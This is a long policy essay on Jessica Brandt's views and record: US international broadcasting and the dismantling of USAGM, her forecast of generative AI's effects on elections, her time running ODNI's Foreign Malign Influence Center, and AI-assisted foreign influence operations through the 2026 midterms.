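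Brandt's evidence therefore shows that VOA had a weak brand on social media, but it doesn't show that few Latin Americans encountered its work. Her budget argument is also less certain, because a cheap service seems to have reached a great many people through local partners. Neither set of numbers measures persuasion. When Hagerty asked Bennett how USAGM knew that it was advancing freedom and democracy, she listed more than 30 indicators in a written reply but acknowledged that nobody could attribute such changes solely to the agency.

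There was still a good strategic reason for choosing the region. Brandt told a House subcommittee on June 21, 2023, that Russia was looking for friends there. If she was right, a popular television channel suits Russia's aims unusually well, and a competing broadcaster is a more relevant response than better cyber defenses.

Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the hearing, asked whether Latin America and Africa should have their own broadcasters, like Radio Free Europe. Brandt saw "considerable wisdom" in studying a smaller step, opening a regional bureau in Latin America, because people based there could recruit freelance reporters and build trust with local activists and journalists. She did not address Africa. When Senator Pete Ricketts asked how worried she was about deepfakes and how the United States should respond, she described the danger, including that liars could dismiss genuine videos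 of themselves as fake, but did not say what to do about it.

### Can a campaign leave its broadcasters independent?

A law known as the editorial firewall bars US officials from interfering in the journalism of USAGM's networks. Brandt wanted to keep that independence but also gave USAGM "a critical role to play in advancing this strategy", and it is unclear whether a newsroom can do both.

She replied that the broadcasters are useful because they are independent. VOA should show American life in its full complexity and assess US policy critically, which she called "a sign of strength, not weakness". Audiences in struggling democracies might trust a government-funded outlet more if it was honest about its own country's problems.

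This deals well with accuracy but less well with the choice of subjects. A news service can report only true things and still serve as propaganda if officials choose what it covers. Deciding which regions and languages to fund is a normal job for Congress, so Brandt's advice on Latin America doesn't breach the firewall. But she also suggested themes, such as American innovation and entrepreneurship, and said that the networks could highlight autocracies' efforts to undermine democracies. She qualified the latter with "as appropriate" but never explained who would decide. An editor who follows a government's list of themes has given up some independence, even if the list is sensible.

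Hagerty cited Brandt on the importance of the information contest, and Bennett's description of USAGM's work as a weapon. He then drew the conclusion that Brandt had avoided, that USAGM's activity should be "supportive of our foreign policy" and aligned with national security. Brandt had said that information "may be" the most consequential terrain, but Hagerty left out the "may be". Another witness, the former State Department official David Stilwell, wanted much tighter coordination of messages across the government, modeled on the Cold War's US Information Agency.

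Stilwell and Brandt both appealed to George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped American policy toward the Soviet Union. Brandt cited his warning against becoming like one's opponent. Stilwell quoted a memorandum in which Kennan listed the methods of political warfare, including covert support for friendly groups and "black" psychological warfare. Advocates of either a restrained or an aggressive information policy can thus cite Kennan, and Brandt's word "campaigns" could describe either policy.

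Her commitment to an open internet raises a similar problem. She and Wirtschafter had opposed removing Chinese state media from search results, and she told the Senate that USAGM should keep funding tools for getting around censorship. Yet she also wanted cyber operations against "malign activity online". Disrupting a covert troll farm is easier to defend than blocking a news site, but she did not specify in her testimony which foreign speech Washington may disrupt and which it must tolerate. The only limits she stated were that such measures be appropriate and within existing legal authority.

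### The dismantling of USAGM

In March 2025 the Trump administration began to dismantle USAGM, the opposite of what Brandt had recommended. According to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, maintained by the advocacy group #SaveVOA, the agency put 1,042 employees on leave, fired contractors and suspended VOA's broadcasts. VOA had worked in 49 languages, but by October 2026 it was broadcasting in eight, none of them English. VOA's main English website resumed that month with translated stories from the remaining services.

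Officials justified the cuts by citing disagreements with the networks' content, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). The committee supported the broadcasters' lawsuits and argued that editorial independence is essential to the broadcasters' credibility and their reporters' safety. A separate suit by VOA journalists alleges that the administration has imposed "viewpoint-based restrictions" on their reporting, a claim on which the court has not ruled.

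Congress did not go along with the closure. It gave USAGM $652.7 million for the 2026 fiscal year, although the administration had asked for only $153 million, according to State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), an entry updated since. The courts have been slower to produce results:

- In March 2026 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ordered the government to undo the cuts. An appeals court soon suspended the part of his ruling that would have sent employees back to work.
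- Also in 2026, a federal judge voided the appointment of the agency's interim chief, as Democracy Now!'s *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump Admin Illegally Fired Head* (2026) recounts.
- In September Lamberth asked how much of the appropriation USAGM had spent. The government replied in October that parts of the case were moot because the agency had since changed its operations.
- On November 10 an appeals court held that officials had illegally fired VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, because only an independent, bipartisan board can approve his removal.

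The State Department's inspector general found that the agency could not show it had sufficiently weighed the costs and benefits of its cuts, most of which it made in a single day. *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that paid leave for employees who had received layoff notices was costing $3.2 million every two weeks. *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week* (Hong, 2026) put the number of people on this leave at 420. At $1.6 million a week, less than seven weeks of paid leave cost as much as VOA's Latin America division did in 2023.

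Berman (2025), in *Why the U.S. is losing the battle for hearts and minds*, agrees with many of the criticisms the administration made of USAGM but argues that the administration should have reformed the agency instead of destroying it. In the six months before he wrote, RT had extended its Spanish-language broadcasting to Chile, and Russia's Sputnik had started a Portuguese radio service in Rio de Janeiro. He does not show that Russia expanded because the United States had withdrawn, and Brandt had described a growing Russian audience in the region two years earlier.

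The legal fight matters as much to Brandt's strategy as the lost airtime, because she relied on the firewall to protect editorial independence. The administration silenced most of VOA without having to win an argument over any particular story. The November ruling confirms that Congress gave VOA's director real protection, but it came more than a year after the firing, when most of the language services were still off the air.

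## Generative AI in elections: her 2023 forecast and her intelligence post

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Brandt left open how to respond to deepfakes. By the autumn she had a fuller forecast of how generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, might affect the 2024 election. She first gave it in a September interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, *AI’s Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt*. On November 8 she submitted a written version, *Statement of Jessica Brandt* (2023), to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held to prepare AI legislation.

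### Four risks and several hedges

Brandt warned of four overlapping risks:

- Deepfakes are realistic fabricated recordings or images of real people. A foreign state could release one just before the vote as an "October surprise". Brandt expected fakes of the presidential candidates to fail quickly. She worried more about lesser-known targets, for example a "leaked" phone call in which an election official seems to admit malfeasance.
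- Language models can write huge numbers of messages that all differ. Operators could flood the inboxes of members of Congress and mislead them about what voters want. Many systems for detecting fake accounts look for repeated text, so varied text would also make campaigns harder to find.
- Propagandists could test many messages cheaply and spread the ones that work, or use robocalls that listen to a voter and answer. They could also write better phishing messages, which trick people into giving hackers access. Russia used phishing to get the material it leaked in 2016.
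- People who know that fakes are common may stop believing that anyone can establish the truth. Politicians can then dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

She considered this last risk the most important. It can arise without anyone making a convincing deepfake, and she compared it to perception hacking, in which the expectation of interference causes the harm.

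Brandt called any forecast "inherently conjectural" and thought AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones. In many cases she saw no clear reason to use AI, since simpler fakes would probably work as well. In 2020, for instance, photographs of supposedly discarded ballots fueled conspiracy theories without any AI. She expected China to gain more from AI's help with persuasion than from lower costs, because Beijing has plenty of money but often misreads foreign societies.

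### Why partial labeling might backfire

Her interviewer, James Lindsay, asked whether watermarks could solve the problem. Brandt supported work on content provenance, methods of showing where content came from. But she said many platforms would have to adopt these methods and users would have to understand the provenance information.

She also feared that incomplete labeling could do harm. Tools for detecting AI content were unreliable, and platforms that labeled only some of it would be "inadvertently blessing" the rest. If 10 of every 100 videos are fake and labels catch four, six of the remaining 96 are still fake. Unlabeled videos have become slightly more reliable, but a viewer who assumes they are all genuine is easier to fool. The harm therefore depends on how much more people trust a video because it has no label, which Brandt did not estimate. Platforms would also have to decide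 what counts as AI-generated, since a retouched photograph is very different from an invented event.

Her other suggestions were more conventional. She wanted disclosure rules for political advertising to cover paid influencers who might be using AI, and she wanted social media companies to verify the accounts of trustworthy sources of election information. She also wanted the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help election officials defend themselves against phishing. She acknowledged that each of these measures had gaps and said several were needed at once.

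### Running the Foreign Malign Influence Center

In late 2023 Brandt became the first permanent director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC). The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its job was to combine what those agencies knew about foreign malign influence, the US government's term for hostile, covert or coercive foreign efforts to sway American politics or opinion. In the September interview Brandt had praised the center as a rough equivalent of the National Counterterrorism Center.

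An acting director ran FMIC before Brandt, according to The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential race*. The New Yorker (2024), whose reporter interviewed Brandt at the center, reported that it had roughly a dozen staff in early 2024 and about two dozen that October. The Record dates the center to 2021, while The New Yorker writes that it opened in 2022.

Brandt's deputy, a career official, also served as election threats executive, the intelligence agencies' lead on election security. Staff joined the FBI and CISA in briefing the congressional intelligence committees, and also spoke to state and local election officials.

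### AI in the 2024 election

In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024*, the intelligence agencies concluded that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. Russia, which favored Donald Trump over Kamala Harris, had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies had not seen it use AI in an operation aimed at the election's outcome.

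This matches Brandt's forecast well but isn't an independent test of it, because she ran the office responsible for bringing the agencies' analysis together. Outside research supports some of her warnings better than others.

Her hedge about deepfakes proved more accurate than her warning. Russia had produced AI fakes but released some more widely than others. ODNI's most specific examples were a staged video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, and altered recordings of Harris's speeches. CNN (2024) reported that Chinese and Iranian operatives had prepared AI content for the 2020 election but decided not to release it.

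The evidence is stronger for the risk of large volumes of text. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* examined several known operations, including China's Spamouflage and Russia's Doppelgänger, and found that AI had made them faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low. However, ODNI's mid-September and late October updates do not mention anyone flooding congressional inboxes, the use of AI that Brandt thought could most directly weaken democratic government.

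The most serious objection to her forecast concerns personalized persuasion. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Cheaper messages don't help much if messages rarely change votes. But these experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so they are weaker evidence about the robocalls Brandt described, which would hold a conversation with each voter.

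Disbelief in objective truth is the hardest risk to verify. ODNI reported that foreign governments wanted to undermine confidence in American democracy, but that doesn't show they succeeded. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content, but a worried person can still believe that the truth is knowable. They also suggest that alarm about AI may reduce trust in democracy. If so, warnings like Brandt's could worsen the problem she thought most important.

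### When to warn the public

Brandt had recognized this difficulty in 2023, when she said that officials have to inform people about manipulation without feeding their mistrust. She then faced it herself at FMIC. In *Are We Ready?*, a November 2025 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, she described the procedure. Senior career officials from several agencies judged each case by criteria that dated from the first Trump administration. The intelligence had to be credible, specific and actionable, and the activity had to be foreign and malign. She defined "malign" as "subversive, undeclared, criminal, or coercive."

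The officials also asked whether a warning would help the foreign government by publicizing a fake that few people had seen. They could instead privately notify the target, or the person the operation was using to spread its message.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) shows one way of handling the problem. ODNI said Russia was behind a fabricated claim that the Democratic vice-presidential candidate had committed crimes earlier in his career, but did not repeat the details. It also said that foreign actors almost certainly could not change enough votes to affect the presidential result without being detected. The update cannot show whether this reassured or worried voters.

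Russia was helping one candidate, so any accurate warning about its work was useful to the other, which made the choice harder. The New Yorker wrote that people immediately spun the agencies' warnings for partisan advantage.

Much of the credit for the 2024 work belongs to the agencies jointly, since the updates gave the judgment of the whole intelligence community. A biography from the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's current employer, credits FMIC under Brandt with a process for using the agencies' forensic tools on suspected AI fakes. It also says the center shared more information with the public than in any earlier election, which "earned praise from both sides of the aisle". Another Council biography mentions "bipartisan praise", but neither biography names anyone who gave it.

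### Cuts to the center

Brandt left in 2025. That summer Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced "ODNI 2.0," a plan to cut the office's staff by more than 40% and save $700 million a year. The plan, whose stated purpose was to remove redundant work, included closing FMIC. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reports that many of the center's duties went to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the National Intelligence Council. ODNI argued that the old structure raised constitutional concerns about coordination with social media companies.

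*Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, replied that Gabbard had falsely equated the center's work with censoring Americans. It argued that FMIC had exposed Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations in 2024 and that the cuts would leave Americans less protected. Brandt's account supports part of this reply. She said the government's proper role was to reveal a foreign adversary's hidden involvement and let citizens decide for themselves, and that intelligence agencies did not monitor Americans' protected speech online.

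The procedure she described would limit what the government says, but it doesn't fully address ODNI's objection to contact with companies. A company might treat a tip from an intelligence agency as a request to remove a post. One of her biographies lists better engagement with the technology sector among her achievements, so such contact took place. Nextgov's account gives no example of FMIC using this contact to suppress an American's speech.

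### The 2026 midterms

For months it was unclear who was leading the intelligence agencies' work on the midterms. In the spring of 2026 Nextgov reported that two officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, would share the job of election threats executive. An ODNI spokesperson said that briefings were on par with those in earlier election years. But for the first time in nearly a decade, the public assessment of worldwide threats, released in 2026, did not describe foreign threats to American elections. CISA had also lost about a third of its workforce in a year.

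The agencies kept collecting intelligence but had more trouble passing it on. Two days before the vote, CNN reported, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). However, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, reported that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, had better access under a new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton.

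In October Warner and Himes told reporters about a classified assessment that Congress had just received. They said Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and that no country was trying to hack election systems or change votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). In 2024 the public could read the agencies' own written judgments. A warning from two politicians whose party was the target is much easier to dismiss as partisan, even if it is accurate.

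President Trump had made a different claim in July, when he told the nation that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted elections or miscounted ballots, and that the Chinese actions he cited involved legally acquiring voter rolls. Himes said Democrats had prepared for the possibility that Trump would not accept the results, CBS News reported.

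Researchers were able to detect the use of AI in Russia's campaign. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described invented accusations against Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets. Researchers and lawmakers considered these tactics familiar, which fits Brandt's expectation that AI would mostly strengthen old methods.

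One case closely resembled her "October surprise". On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video with links to Russia falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it. Brandt argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give such a claim more credibility than any social media post could.

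In 2023 Brandt warned that language models sometimes invent sources. Her newer concern is a different one, that chatbots repeat falsehoods invented by a foreign government. It is reasonable, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

These reports predate election day and describe what operators published, not how voters responded. Lindsay notes that too many things affect a vote for anyone to isolate the effect of an influence operation.

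### Her views since leaving government

Brandt has been a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, since May 2025. She writes about AI and influence operations there, and in July 2026 she and her colleague Adam Segal published the results of a survey of 350 experts about AI's future.

Brandt's biggest worry seems to have changed. In 2023 it was that people would stop believing in objective truth. In November 2025 she talked most about China getting better at persuasion by using large amounts of data to analyze public opinion and then testing many variations of a message. She had mentioned this possibility in 2023, but by 2025 she had an example. Researchers at Vanderbilt University had published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that had built profiles of more than 100 members of Congress, by her recollection. In the documents, the firm acknowledged working for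 the Chinese government. The documents are good evidence of the firm's ambition, but the profiles alone don't show that it could change anyone's mind.

Firms like this also make it harder to find out which government is behind a campaign. Brandt recalled that policymakers constantly asked her whether a piece of content was real or synthetic. She came to think it mattered more whether a foreign government was responsible and what it wanted, neither of which can be determined from an AI label.

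Iran's propaganda during its 2026 war with the United States gave Brandt another reason to doubt labels. Iranian embassies mocked Trump on X, and pro-Iranian influencers made popular Lego-style AI videos. Official Iranian accounts on X received roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days of the war, though Brandt cautioned that reach is not the same as persuasion. Nobody mistook the Lego videos for real footage, so detecting or labeling them would have achieved nothing. Brandt (2026) wrote in *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, "You can’t fact-check a joke." Her 2023 forecast had concentrated on deception and did not anticipate this kind of propaganda.

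Her forecast covered espionage and hacking mainly through phishing, but she has since said more about both. She expects AI to help intelligence analysts translate and search captured documents, but also to make spies' work harder, because cameras can identify people by their faces or the way they walk. In cyberspace, she thinks AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers still need to succeed only once, but defense costs more than attack, so defenders may benefit more from cheaper tools.

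Brandt has hardly changed her view of AI's overall importance. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (September 2026), she wrote about the International Burke Institute, a supposed research organization that a Russia-linked operation had used ChatGPT to promote. The operation instructed ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs that its users were Russian. Brandt concluded that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such campaigns, almost the same judgment that ODNI had published two years earlier.

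The details support her caution. Most of the posts got few views, and the operators used AI for promotion but mostly plagiarized the research. OpenAI (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet. In October OpenAI exposed more Russian and Iranian campaigns. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that those that placed false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Both cases suggest that operators can now produce text easily but have much more trouble gaining credibility.

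Brandt's main new proposal is for AI companies to publish regular reports on how influence operations use their products, as social media companies already do. AI companies can see activity that governments and platforms cannot, such as operators drafting performance reviews that describe their own campaigns. The reports would partly replace the public information that FMIC used to provide, but they would miss operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because that leaves no record with the model's developer.
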